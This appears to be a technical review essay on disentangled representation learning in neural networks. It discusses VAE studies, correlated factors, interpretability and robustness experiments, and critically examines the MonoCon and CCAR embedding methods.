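The variables *a* and *b* are also independent, and each follows the same bell curve. A decoder that computes size *s* and colour *c* from *a* and *b* and then draws the image will produce exactly the same collection of images as a decoder that takes *s* and *c* directly. We therefore can't tell from the images which pair is the "real" one, even though changing *a* alone changes both size and colour.

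The argument also works for factors whose distribution changes shape under rotation, such as factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. One can transform each factor to follow a bell curve, rotate the transformed factors together, and then map each result back to the range from 0 to 1. The new quantities have the original distribution, but each depends on every factor. There are infinitely many such mixtures. The same method can mix two independent groups of factors, so looking for groups instead of single dimensions does not avoid the problem.

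The theorem assumes nothing about the network or the images, but real methods do, for example through the separate noise in each dimension, and their assumptions may happen to suit the data. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested how well these assumptions work in practice.

### Twelve thousand models

The study covered six kinds of VAE, each with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points, on seven image sets with known factors. That made more than 12,000 networks, all with ten-dimensional embeddings and the same basic architecture.

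Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of the random embeddings drawn during training. But researchers normally use the encoder's means as the embedding, and the total correlation of the means generally rose. Added noise can explain this difference. Suppose two means each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.9. Adding independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each brings the total variance of each dimension to 1 and reduces the correlation to 0.09. The correlation would be strong in a heat map of the means but barely visible in one of the random draws. One method, DIP-VAE-I, directly penalises covariance between the means, and its means stayed close to uncorrelated.

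The random starting point affected disentanglement scores more than the choice of method did. The method explained 37% of the variance, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the starting point accounted for the remaining 41%. Settings chosen with one score on one image set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings 80.7% of the time when the researchers changed only the starting point. When they used a different score and different images, the figure was 54.9%, barely better than chance. Someone without labels therefore had no reliable way to pick out a disentangled network.

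To test usefulness, Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the factors from each embedding. They divided the accuracy after 100 labelled examples by the accuracy after 10,000, so a network that made learning from few examples easier would score closer to 1. More disentangled embeddings did not reliably score higher. They gave better accuracy overall on some image sets, but a high disentanglement score may partly reflect how much information an embedding holds. The researchers did not test interpretability, and they warned that the result could change with networks that disentangle more reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the longer version of the study, draws the slightly softer conclusion that more disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of examples needed.

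A later paper, *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022), explains when a disentangled embedding should help. It compares a disentangled embedding with a linear mixture of it. An ordinary linear classifier can undo the mixing, so the best-fitting classifier makes the same predictions from either embedding. The disentangled one has an advantage only if training also pushes the classifier to use few dimensions. To decide whether an object is red, such a classifier needs one number from an embedding with a separate colour dimension, but two from the mixture of *a* and *b*. The benefit also depends on the task, and there may be none if the task needs every factor.

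### Training on correlated factors

The image sets in these tests contained every combination of factors equally often, which real data seldom do. Träuble and colleagues give the example of body height and foot length, which are strongly correlated.

An ordinary VAE can fit the data better by mixing correlated factors, such as height and foot length, because its prior treats the dimensions as independent. If each factor had its own dimension, the decoder would generate tall people with tiny feet far more often than they occur in the data. Träuble and colleagues prove that with an independent prior and correlated factors, the model can match the data perfectly only if its embedding is entangled. When the factors are independent, a disentangled embedding is among the best solutions.

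They trained 4,260 networks to see what happens in practice. In one experiment, they correlated object size with azimuth (the viewing angle) in Shapes3D, a set of images of coloured 3D shapes. When the correlation was strong, the networks typically encoded the two factors in two dimensions, each of which carried both. One dimension followed the main trend, in which size and angle rise together, and the other followed the smaller deviations from it.

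Träuble and colleagues measured how hard it was to separate each pair of factors in the embedding. Under the strongest correlation, the score for size and angle was 0.38, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs. It fell to 0.13 under weak correlation and 0.08 without any. The effect was much smaller on two other image sets. Under the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 on one, compared with 0.13 for the other pairs, and 0.20 on the second, compared with 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores calculated over all the factors did not reveal the problem.

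The Shapes3D embedding was still well organised at the level of groups. Two dimensions mixed size and angle, and the network examined most closely had separated the remaining factors well. A table of factors against dimensions would show the mixed pair as a two-by-two block, but a correlation matrix of the dimensions probably would not, because the two dimensions capture a main trend and the deviations at right angles to it, which are roughly uncorrelated.

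The mixed pair was also easy to repair. A linear regression on the two dimensions, fitted with labels for only 100 images, reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17. This repair failed when the mixture spread over more than two dimensions, or when a factor, such as colour, had no natural order. Another solution was to train on pairs of images that differ in only one factor, without labels for which one. Networks trained this way often reached a perfect DCI disentanglement score, however strong the correlation was.

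### Volunteers with sliders

Interpretability was the most common argument for disentanglement, but for years hardly anyone tested it on people. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) showed volunteers two images and asked them to make one match the other, using a slider for each dimension. Someone who understands the dimensions should need only a few deliberate moves.

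The researchers used simple drawings called dSprites, curves made of a straight line plus a wave, and handwritten digits. For the drawings and curves, they compared an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE with an ideal model whose sliders controlled the true factors. Fifteen participants per data set tried all three models. The digits have no known factors, so the researchers compared five trained models, with a separate group of 15 participants for each. Participants had to reach 90% agreement with the target on the drawings and curves, and 75% on the digits. They could skip a question after 30 or 45 seconds.

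| Data | Model | DCI | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| Drawings | VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| Drawings | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Curves | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Curves | VAE | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Curves | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |
| Digits | Autoencoder | – | 38% | 5.6 |
| Digits | VAE | – | 40% | 5.9 |
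| Digits | InfoGAN | – | 51% | 5.7 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE | – | 62% | 5.0 |
| Digits | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% | 3.4 |

The gap between the ordinary autoencoder and the true factors is large and statistically significant, so separate factors do help people when the separation is perfect. The evidence for trained models is weaker. On the digits, a plain VAE was hardly better than an ordinary autoencoder. Adding the penalty on total correlation raised the success rate to 62%, but the model with the highest success rate was also given digit labels. Even that model's advantage over the autoencoder in targets matched (p = 0.0006) missed the study's threshold of 0.00011, which was strict because the researchers ran 435 tests. Its advantage in total error while volunteers were working did meet the threshold.

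The digit experiment also excluded anyone who matched no targets. In the versions with ten dimensions, this and the other entry requirements kept 88% of volunteers for the labelled model but only 42% for the autoencoder. The remaining autoencoder users were probably better than average, so the true gap may be larger than reported.

The VAEs for drawings and curves had the same DCI score, 0.40, but volunteers found the drawings much harder. Comments from a small pilot study suggest why. In the VAE for drawings, three dimensions mostly controlled position and size, and the other two controlled shape and rotation. One participant noticed these groups but had to experiment within them, because two sliders moved the object diagonally. In the VAE for curves, the slope and height of the line each had its own slider, and another participant identified both quickly. Although these are only two people,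 their experience is direct evidence that separating the groups helped and that mixing within a group still made the model harder to use.

The choice of test also affected the result. When volunteers saw examples of one dimension at a time and had to guess its value, they did better on the curves with the ordinary autoencoder (81% correct) than with the true factors (65%). Participants who thought aloud said they matched pictures without trying to understand the dimensions. Sliders avoid that shortcut, but Ross and colleagues doubt that people could use a hundred sliders unless only a few mattered at once.

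### Attacks on the embedding

Willetts, Camuto and colleagues (2019), in *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack*, tested whether the penalty on total correlation also protects a VAE from attack. Their attacker wants the VAE to turn one image into another. To do this, the attacker looks for a small change *d* to the image *x* that minimises

KL(q(z|x + d) ‖ q(z|target)) + λ × (size of d)

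The KL part is small when the altered image has nearly the same embedding as the target, and λ sets how heavily the attack penalizes large changes to the image. The researchers tried 50 values of λ for each pair of images. On every data set, attacks on β-TCVAEs left the embedding further from the target than attacks on ordinary VAEs, though in many cases a very large β began to reduce this protection.

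They also trained classifiers on the embeddings and attacked the underlying VAE. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy under attack was 15% with an ordinary VAE and 46% with a β-TCVAE, although accuracy without an attack was about equal (72% and 69%). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under attack rose from 16% to 26%, but accuracy without an attack fell from 57% to 49%. The attacker tried to match the embedding of an image from another class and did not search for the change that would most increase the classifier's error, so an attack on the VAE and classifier together could do more damage.

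Willetts and colleagues attribute these gains in robustness to noise and smoothness. They found that the gains generally did not come from any noticeable improvement in disentanglement, so they do not take the results as support for the robustness claim. An encoder with very little noise can work like a lookup table, placing unrelated images side by side, so a tiny shift in the embedding changes the output completely. More noise makes the encodings of different images overlap, which forces the decoder to give similar outputs for similar embeddings. The penalty on total correlation increased this overlap whether or not the factors separated.

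A variant with several layers of embeddings was more robust still, with accuracy under attack of 57% on the house numbers and 39% on CIFAR-10, although the penalty applied only to its top layer. A training method can therefore make an embedding both more separated and more robust without one causing the other. To show that separation itself protects a network, researchers would need to compare networks with equally smooth encoders but different degrees of separation.

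### Unseen combinations of factors

The evidence is mostly negative on whether disentanglement helps with new combinations of familiar factors, where its benefit should be clearest. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues left certain combinations out of the training images in *The role of disentanglement in generalisation* (2021), then studied how disentangled models fail on such combinations in *Lost in latent space* (2022). *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) cites the second study as a reason to doubt that disentanglement helps with recombination. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues also reached a negative conclusion in *Visual representation learning does not generalize strongly within the same domain* (2022).

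A later study by Montero and colleagues helps to explain the failures. According to *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), it showed that a model can score highly for disentanglement and still fail on new combinations when the factors interact. Recognising factors is a different ability from combining them, so an encoder may correctly identify "cube" and "blue" in any image even though the decoder has never learned how the two affect each other's appearance.

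A network can also handle new combinations of factors without giving each factor a separate dimension. Träuble and colleagues took the network that had mixed size and viewing angle and gave it images with combinations that had practically no chance of appearing in its training data. It rebuilt them well, and when the researchers plotted the two mixed dimensions, the new images continued the grid formed by the training images. This evidence comes from a close look at one network on simple drawings. As of 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still describes the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear.

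### From single dimensions to groups

Independent component analysis (ICA), an older statistical method, looks for single directions that are independent of one another. It can recover the sources of a linear mixture if they are independent and do not follow bell curves. Recovery is generally not guaranteed for arbitrary non-linear mixtures.

Independent subspace analysis relaxes the goal by looking for groups of directions that are independent of each other, while allowing any dependence inside a group. One group can hold the sine and cosine of an object's orientation, and another its colour. The method cannot determine the coordinates inside a group, because rotating them leaves the group just as independent of the others. Stühmer and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to VAEs by replacing the usual prior with one that changes shape under rotation. Träuble and colleagues say this can help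 a network learn separate subspaces.

Other researchers obtained guarantees by restricting the decoder. An additive decoder draws a separate image for each block of the embedding and adds the images together:

x = g₁(z₁) + g₂(z₂) + …

Here z₁ is a whole block, perhaps everything about one object, and g₁ is the function that draws it. Jung and colleagues summarise a result by Lachapelle and colleagues that, under certain conditions, a network with this kind of decoder that fits the data must recover the true blocks, except for their order and an unknown reversible transformation inside each block.

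The transformation T remains unknown because, if it scrambles the numbers in z₁ reversibly, the decoder can undo it and then draw the object as before. The image is identical, so no amount of data can rule the scrambling out. If information about the first object moved into z₂, however, the two parts of the drawing would depend on both blocks and usually could not be written as a simple sum.

With such a guarantee, a researcher knows where to look for an object, but still needs labels or experiments to find out which number in the block represents its colour. The additive decoder is also a severe restriction, because lighting and artistic style affect the whole picture and cannot be drawn separately and added on. When Jung and colleagues tested an additive decoder on Shapes3D, where factors such as wall colour and viewing angle affect large parts of the image, its DCI score was only 0.03.

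### Training without the independence assumption

Roth and colleagues replaced independence with a weaker requirement, factorised support, which Wang and Jordan had reached separately in 2021. Every combination of the factors' values must be possible, but some can be rarer than others. For example, cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand, but a cow on sand is possible. This requirement is close to Besserve and colleagues' definition of a module.

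To apply this in training, Roth and colleagues take two dimensions at a time and list every pairing of the values that occur in a batch of images. They find the pairing furthest from any real embedding and penalise that distance. If two factors fill a square evenly, rotating it by 45 degrees mixes the factors and leaves empty corners in the range of the new coordinates, which increases the penalty. Correlation alone need not increase it, as long as a few examples have the rarer combinations of values.

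On data without correlations, adding their new penalty to a β-VAE also raised the accuracy of classifiers trained on its embeddings, by 4% when labels were plentiful and by 45% when they were scarce. This is more encouraging than Locatello and colleagues' result, although the penalty may have changed the embeddings in ways other than disentangling them.

The compositional method of Jung and colleagues (2025) divides the encoder's output into ten groups of numbers from the start. During training, the method takes two images, picks each group at random from one or the other, and decodes the mixture. An image generator trained on the same data checks whether the result looks realistic. The encoder then processes the decoded image, and the resulting embedding has to resemble the mixed embedding more than it resembles the embeddings of other images. In the same experiment, the DCI score on Shapes3D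 was 0.18 without these two checks and 0.89 with both.

Both teams tested their methods on Shapes3D with up to three correlated pairs of factors. They set σ, the spread around the trend, to 0.1. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation, and the smallest value Träuble and colleagues used was 0.2.

| Correlated pairs in training | β-VAE | β-VAE with support penalty | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
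| None | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| One | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Two | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Three | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The β-VAE's score fell by almost half with three correlated pairs, while the compositional method's fell by about 0.04, less than the typical variation between its training runs. The columns are only loosely comparable, because Jung and colleagues used a much more powerful decoder and reduced each group to principal components before scoring it. But the stable scores in their column are good evidence that groups can persist despite strong correlations in the training data.

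Researchers must still specify what kind of factor the method should look for. For properties of a whole image, such as wall colour, each group may be exchanged only with its counterpart in the other image, while for separate objects any group may replace any other. Using the object rule on Shapes3D reduced the DCI score from 0.89 to 0.13. With the right rule for each kind of factor, one network separated artistic style from the objects in a scene, and swapping the style group produced the intended style in 96.5% of cases. Jung and colleagues evaluated their embeddings by disentanglement scores, image editing and how well a classifier could predict object properties from them. They did not test the embeddings against attacks or check whether people could understand the groups.

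## MonoCon: blocks produced by a monotonic output layer

In MonoCon, a method Gokhale proposed in September 2025, blocks of correlated dimensions appear when the last part of the network has only non-negative weights. Jung and colleagues divided their embedding into groups before training, but Gokhale doesn't specify any groups, and the training objective doesn't reward them. Gokhale credits the blocks with making the embeddings compact and robust, and expects them to help with interpretability.

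### Supervised contrastive loss

MonoCon starts from a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns an image or a sentence into an embedding, and trains it further with supervised contrastive loss. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced this loss, which is low when examples of the same class lie close together and examples of different classes lie far apart. The network scales every embedding *z* to length 1, so the inner product of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. For image *i* in a batch, the loss is

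−log [ exp(zᵢ · zₚ / τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / τ) ], averaged over *p*

Here *p* runs over the other images of the same class in the batch, and *a* runs over all the other images in the batch, whatever their class. A smaller temperature τ makes the loss more sensitive to differences between cosines. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Gokhale used batches of 256 images and a temperature of 0.1. Suppose a batch holds one other image of the same class, at a cosine of 0.8, and one image of a different class, at 0.2. At that temperature, the exponential for the same-class image is about 400 times the exponential for the other image, and the loss is 0.002. If the two cosines were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

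*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2021) describes the lowest-loss arrangement, in which the classes form a regular simplex, a figure whose corners are all equally far apart (an equilateral triangle for three classes). *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) adds that in this arrangement all embeddings of a class coincide, and the cosine between any two of the *C* class centres is −1/(*C* − 1). The simplex spans *C* − 1 dimensions, so the lowest-loss embedding of 100 classes would use 99.

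The loss depends on the embeddings only through their inner products, so it does not favor blocks that line up with single outputs. The most likely cause of that alignment in MonoCon is the added output network.

### A head that cannot subtract

Gokhale attaches a small network, the head, to the end of the encoder. For images, the encoder is a standard network called ResNet34, which produces an embedding *x* of 512 numbers. The head has 1,024 hidden units *h* and 512 outputs *y*. Leaving out any constant terms, it computes

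h = LeakyReLU(A x), then y = B h

Every entry of the matrices A and B is the square of a trainable number, so none can be negative. Leaky ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero, so its output never falls when its input rises. Raising an entry of *x* therefore never lowers a hidden unit or an output, which makes the head monotonic. Unlike some contrastive methods, MonoCon keeps the head after training and uses its outputs, scaled to length 1, as the embedding.

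Gokhale expected the constraint to remove conflicting features. Suppose two encoder dimensions each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. Their difference has a variance of 3.8, but their sum has a variance of 0.2. An ordinary head can output the difference, while a monotonic head can pass on either dimension or add them, and adding them cancels most of the variation.

Runje and Shankaranarayana (2022), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that networks with sign-constrained weights can approximate only convex functions if they use popular activation functions that don't level off, such as leaky ReLU. As *x* moves along a straight line, an output that has started to rise can't fall again, so the head also can't produce an output that responds only to the middle of a range.

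The encoder has neither limit. It can learn features that suit the head, and the network from pixels to embedding need not be monotonic. The final step, which scales the outputs to length 1, can also break monotonicity. For example, if two outputs change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), their scaled values change from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45). The second value falls even though the head's second output stayed at 1.

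### How the embedding changes during training

Gokhale first trained only the head for ten epochs (passes through the training images), then trained the encoder and head together at the same learning rate. The pre-trained encoder was poorly suited to CIFAR-100 at the start, with a nearest-neighbour accuracy of about 18%.

When joint training began, the encoder's effective dimension (the number of principal components that hold 99% of the variance) dropped sharply, then gradually recovered. The effective dimension of the head's output rose throughout, from 2 to 17. Gokhale had expected the head to start with many dimensions and discard some, and calls the observed process "embedding distillation". In this account, the head at first blocks most of the encoder's features and later combines the improved features into a richer output.

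The heat maps show a similar progression. The head's output already had a simple block structure at the beginning, and training refined those blocks and added new ones. The encoder's features were strongly correlated at first and later became more entangled. The early blocks may come more from the non-negative weights than from anything the network has learned about images. But the ten epochs of preparation had already trained the head, so the heat maps do not show what an untrained head would produce.

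The effective dimension also depends on when training stops. The main CIFAR-100 result, with an effective dimension of 14, comes from another run, which stopped at a different point because Gokhale checked its accuracy at different intervals. The run that reached 17 was slightly more accurate (77.69% against 77.01%). Gokhale suggests using early stopping to choose between compactness and accuracy.

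### Results on images and sentences

The main measure for images is 5-nearest-neighbour accuracy, the share of query images whose class matches the most common class among the five stored images with the closest embeddings. Gokhale compared MonoCon with the same encoder trained without a head and, on CIFAR-100, also with a head that had the same layout but unrestricted weights.

The language experiment used MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, and the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) dataset. The loss treated two sentences as members of the same class if one implied the other. The score was the rank correlation between the similarity of two sentences' embeddings and human ratings of how similar the sentences are.

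| Data | Network | Accuracy or score (%) | Effective dimension | Reconstruction error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Encoder alone | 77.75 | 125 | 6.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary head | 78.32 | 78 | 4.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | MonoCon | 77.01 | 14 | 4.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | Encoder alone | 94.36 | 21 | 3.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | MonoCon | 94.54 | 7 | 3.22 |
| SNLI | Encoder alone | 81.78 | 292 | 9.74 |
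| SNLI | MonoCon | 81.25 | 86 | 6.92 |

The evidence for compactness is strong. On CIFAR-100, MonoCon used about a ninth as many dimensions as the encoder alone and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. The ordinary head still left an effective dimension of 78, so adding a head does not by itself explain the reduction. MonoCon also used fewer dimensions for ten classes than for a hundred, although nobody set the number of dimensions in either case. The SNLI result is less impressive because the sentence encoder scored 82.03% before this training, higher than both trained versions.

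MonoCon's embeddings also lose little retrieval accuracy when compressed. Gokhale kept only the first 16 principal components of each CIFAR-100 embedding and measured Recall@1, the share of query images whose nearest neighbour has the right class. MonoCon scored 74.2%, the ordinary head 58.6% and the encoder alone 47.6%. Before compression, all three had scored between 74% and 77%. This advantage is useful for searching large image collections. But the compressed encoder still had a 5-nearest-neighbour accuracy of 77.2%, so it had kept most of the information about classes. The large gap between the encoder's Recall@1 and its 5-nearest-neighbour accuracy is odd and worth checking in a second experiment.

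The reported settings use one random seed, 42, so how much the results vary between runs is unknown. A comparison with an ordinary 14-output head would also show whether the stable retrieval requires monotonicity or only a small number of dimensions.

### Do the blocks explain the results?

Randomly rotating MonoCon's embeddings would almost certainly destroy the blocks, but it would not change the accuracy, Recall@1, effective dimension or reconstruction error. These results therefore cannot depend on having blocks in the network's own coordinates. The constraint may cause both the blocks and the compactness, but the measurements do not support Gokhale's conclusion that the compactness and robustness follow from the blocks.

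Low effective dimension makes strong correlations more likely. If all 512 dimensions had equal variance and 14 components held 99% of it, the typical (root-mean-square) correlation between two dimensions would have to be at least 0.26. With 125 components, the minimum is 0.08. A heat map of MonoCon should therefore look more colourful than one of the encoder alone. But the correlations could still be spread evenly over the matrix, so the clear groups Gokhale found need a further explanation.

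The lack of blocks in the ordinary head is also hard to interpret. If its last layer is linear, as is usual, that layer's weights can absorb any rotation of the embedding without changing the loss. The embedding's coordinates are then largely arbitrary, so it could contain groups that don't appear in the heat map. Non-negative weights rule out most rotations, because those would make some weights negative.

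Gokhale measures robustness only by the reconstruction error on new images, and doesn't test attacks, corrupted inputs or a different kind of data. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* had already tested corrupted inputs, and found that its loss improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged photographs.

The 99% rule also limits the reconstruction error on the training images, whether or not the embedding has blocks. The discarded components hold at most 1% of the variance, and embeddings of length 1 have a total variance of at most 1, so the error spread over 512 coordinates is at most √(0.01/512), or 4.4 thousandths. On new images, the errors of the two heads are just below this limit, at 4.13 and 4.15 thousandths, while the error of the encoder alone is 6.40. As a share of squared length, the heads lose about 0.9% and the encoder 2.1%. The main directions of both heads therefore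 carry over to new images better than the encoder's, but the head without visible blocks does almost exactly as well as MonoCon. MonoCon's advantage is that it needs 14 components for this instead of 78.

MonoCon's compactness could make it less robust to attack. If the centres of 100 classes, all of length 1, differed in only 14 dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between two centres would be at least 0.24, compared with 0.01 in the ideal simplex. Some classes would have to lie closer together, so an attacker might not need to move an embedding as far to change its class.

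Gokhale inferred disentanglement from the heat maps and said that it has "massive implications for interpretability", but did not directly test disentanglement or interpretability. Gokhale did not identify what any block represents, switch a block off or ask people to use the blocks. CIFAR-100 would allow a simple first test, because its 100 classes belong to 20 broader groups, such as fish and flowers. If each block represented a concept like these, switching it off should mostly reduce accuracy on the classes in one group.

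### Correlations from squared weights alone

Squared weights create correlations even when they are random. Consider two outputs of a single linear layer with *n* inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and y′ = w′₁x₁ + … + w′ₙxₙ

The inputs are independent of each other, and each has a variance of 1. Only terms that share an input contribute to the covariance of the two outputs, so the covariance is the sum of the products wᵢw′ᵢ. The variance of *y* is the sum of the squares wᵢ². With many inputs, both outputs have nearly the same variance, and the correlation is close to

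(mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

If each weight *w* is the square of a number *g* drawn from a standard normal distribution, the mean of *w* is the mean of *g*², which is 1, and the mean of *w*² is the mean of *g*⁴, which is 3. The correlation is therefore about 1/3. With 512 inputs, most pairs of outputs will be within a few hundredths of that value. Without the squaring, the mean weight and the expected correlation would both be zero. The exact value depends on the distribution of *g*. If *g* is drawn uniformly from a range centred on zero, the correlation is 5/9.

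Hoedt and Klambauer (2023), in *Principled Weight Initialisation for Input-Convex Neural Networks*, derive general formulas for such layers, from which the ratio above follows. They conclude that outputs of layers with non-negative weights must be correlated unless all the weights are zero. They also observe that the correlation tends to move towards 1 over successive layers. This happens because correlated inputs make the outputs more correlated. With squared bell-curve weights, a correlation of just 0.05 between every pair of 512 inputs raises the expected correlation between outputs from 0.33 to about 0.93, because the shared part of the inputs adds up while the separate parts average out. This may also explain why MonoCon's output starts with an effective dimension of only 2, and why its accuracy fell sharply when Gokhale gave the head a second hidden layer.

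The 1/3 figure applies to one linear layer with independent inputs, whereas MonoCon's head has two layers with a Leaky ReLU between them, its inputs are correlated, and training changes its weights. The calculation also predicts roughly the same correlation for every pair of outputs, which would appear as one large block.

Scaling the embedding to length 1 can split that block. Suppose four outputs rise together from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (2, 2, 1.2, 1.2). After scaling, they change from (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to about (0.61, 0.61, 0.36, 0.36), so the first two rise and the last two fall. If nothing else varies, the heat map will show two perfect blocks even though the embedding contains only one changing quantity. The two blocks here are strongly negatively correlated, whereas Gokhale reports weak correlations between groups. Scaling therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the trained network.

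A head with random squared weights would be a suitable control. A researcher could attach it to the trained encoder, scale its outputs in the same way, and score its blocks on the same images, for example with Newman's *Q*. Repeating this with many random heads would show the range of scores that the architecture and the encoder's features produce when the head is untrained. A MonoCon score well above that range would be evidence of learned blocks. A stricter control would shuffle the trained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but changes which units they connect.

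### More direct tests of monotonic networks

Other researchers have tested monotonic networks on data with known factors and under attack. In *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) trained autoencoders on images of an elliptical spot whose width, height and brightness varied. Their networks place a learned curve on each connection. The DCI disentanglement score was 72.6 out of 100 with monotonic curves, 10.1 with unrestricted curves and 27.6 for an ordinary network. A monotonic network of a different design scored 68.0, so the benefit was not specific to one architecture.

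These results show that monotonicity can help separate factors, but the data strongly favoured a monotonic network. Krasnov and colleagues designed the images so that raising any factor could only make pixels brighter, and gave the embedding exactly three dimensions for the three factors. In photographs, turning an object brightens some pixels and darkens others. The monotonic network was also less accurate at reconstructing the images than the unrestricted version, and Krasnov and colleagues did not look for blocks of several dimensions.

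Krasnov and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a monotonic network can reproduce the neighbourhoods of any smooth embedding with at most twice as many dimensions. For example, two dimensions that store x₁ and x₂ separately can replace one that computes x₁ − x₂. This is compatible with MonoCon's compactness because the theorem limits the total number of outputs, whereas effective dimension measures how many directions hold most of the variance. MonoCon can also retrain its encoder to avoid features that need subtraction.

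The closest evidence on robustness to attack comes from a language model. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) trained T5-small, a model with about 60 million parameters, to summarise news articles, with the weights in parts of the model constrained to be non-negative. They attacked the model with HotFlip, which replaced up to five tokens per article and counted as successful if it raised the model's loss by more than 10%. The attack succeeded on 19% of 100 articles, compared with 63% for a model trained the same way without the constraint. Summary quality fell slightly, from 25.0 to 24.2 on a standard measure of overlap with reference summaries.

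HotFlip chooses its replacements using the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Cooper and colleagues suggest that monotonicity weakens these gradients, so some of the improvement may have come from harmful replacements being harder to find rather than fewer. They also tried placing a fixed sequence of tokens before every article, but this had almost no effect on any of the models. They did not measure correlations between dimensions, so the constraint may have produced the improvement without blocks.

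## CCAR: one block of features for each class

Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR), which Samanta and colleagues published in April 2026, assigns every dimension of the embedding to a class before training. It then penalises activity in dimensions assigned to classes other than the input's. The meaning of each block is therefore known from the start, whereas the blocks in MonoCon appear without anyone choosing them in advance.

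### Assigning dimensions to classes

With D dimensions and C classes, each class receives K = D/C dimensions. Samanta and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard image network with a 512-dimensional embedding, on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, two image sets with 100 classes each. That gives K = 5.12. Blocks need a whole number of dimensions, so each class could have five, with 12 dimensions left over.

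For an image with embedding *h* and label *y*, let O be the set of dimensions that belong to the other classes. The penalty is the mean squared activity in that set:

P = (1/|O|) × Σ hⱼ², summed over all *j* in O

Training minimises

cross-entropy + λP

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is low when the network gives the labelled class a high probability. Samanta's team tried values of λ from 0.1 to 5 and chose 3.

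Suppose embeddings have six dimensions, two for each of three classes, and an image has the embedding (2, 1, 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0.2). If its label is class 1, the last four dimensions are forbidden. The squares of their values add up to 0.30, so P is 0.075 and the penalty adds 0.225 to the loss. If the label is class 2, the forbidden dimensions include the first two, which have the largest values, so the penalty adds about 3.8.

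The network can still use forbidden dimensions if they improve classification enough, and the separation is far from complete. With perfect separation, about 99% of the dimensions would be inactive for any one image. In practice, about 58% were inactive on CIFAR-100 and 28% on ImageNet-100, compared with 11% and less than 2% for cross-entropy alone. A dimension counted as inactive only if its value was below 0.00001, so many of the "active" ones may be very weak.

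The heat map of cosines between dimensions shows sharp blocks without clustering because its rows are ordered by assigned class. A correlation matrix should show blocks too. With C equally common classes, if each dimension had one fixed value for its own class and zero for all others, the correlation would be 1 within a block and −1/(C − 1) across blocks, or about −0.01 for 100 classes. Such blocks confirm that the penalty worked, but they are not a discovery about how networks organise information.

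The scheme fails when classes outnumber dimensions. With 1,000 classes and 512 dimensions, K would be 0.51, and at least 488 classes would have no dimension of their own. Rotating the blocks wouldn't help, because 512 dimensions allow only 512 directions at right angles to one another. Classes often outnumber dimensions in practice. *Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) gives the example of face recognition, with more than 85,000 classes and often 512 dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, add language models and retrieval systems. An engineer could give one block to each group of similar classes, but would then need another way to separate the classes within a group.

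### The stability margin

Samanta and colleagues also derive how much an embedding must change before the network picks the wrong class. The last layer gives class *k* the score wₖ · h, where wₖ is a list of weights. They assume an ideal network, in which *h* is zero outside the block of the correct class *y*, and each wₖ is zero outside block *k*. Let *d* be a change to the embedding, and dₖ the part of it in block *k*. Class *k* overtakes class *y* when

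wₖ · (h + d) > w_y · (h + d)

wₖ · dₖ > w_y · h + w_y · d_y

‖dₖ‖ > (w_y · h + w_y · d_y) / ‖wₖ‖

The second line follows because wₖ · h is zero and each list of weights responds only to its own block. The third holds because an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths.

For example, suppose every list of weights has length 1, and *h* has length 5 and points in the same direction as w_y. A change to the rival's block alone must be longer than 5 to give the rival the higher score. But a change in both blocks that lowers the correct class's activity by 2.5 and raises the rival's by 2.5 makes the scores equal, and its length is only 3.54.

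This margin is no larger than the one ordinary training tends towards. According to *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026), classifiers trained to the end arrange their class centres in a regular simplex, as long as there are at most D + 1 classes. For 100 classes, the cosine between two centres is −0.01, compared with zero for CCAR. With the same lengths as in the example, the smallest harmful change is 3.55. CCAR can therefore gain an advantage only if networks trained with it come closer in practice to its ideal than ordinary networks come to the simplex.

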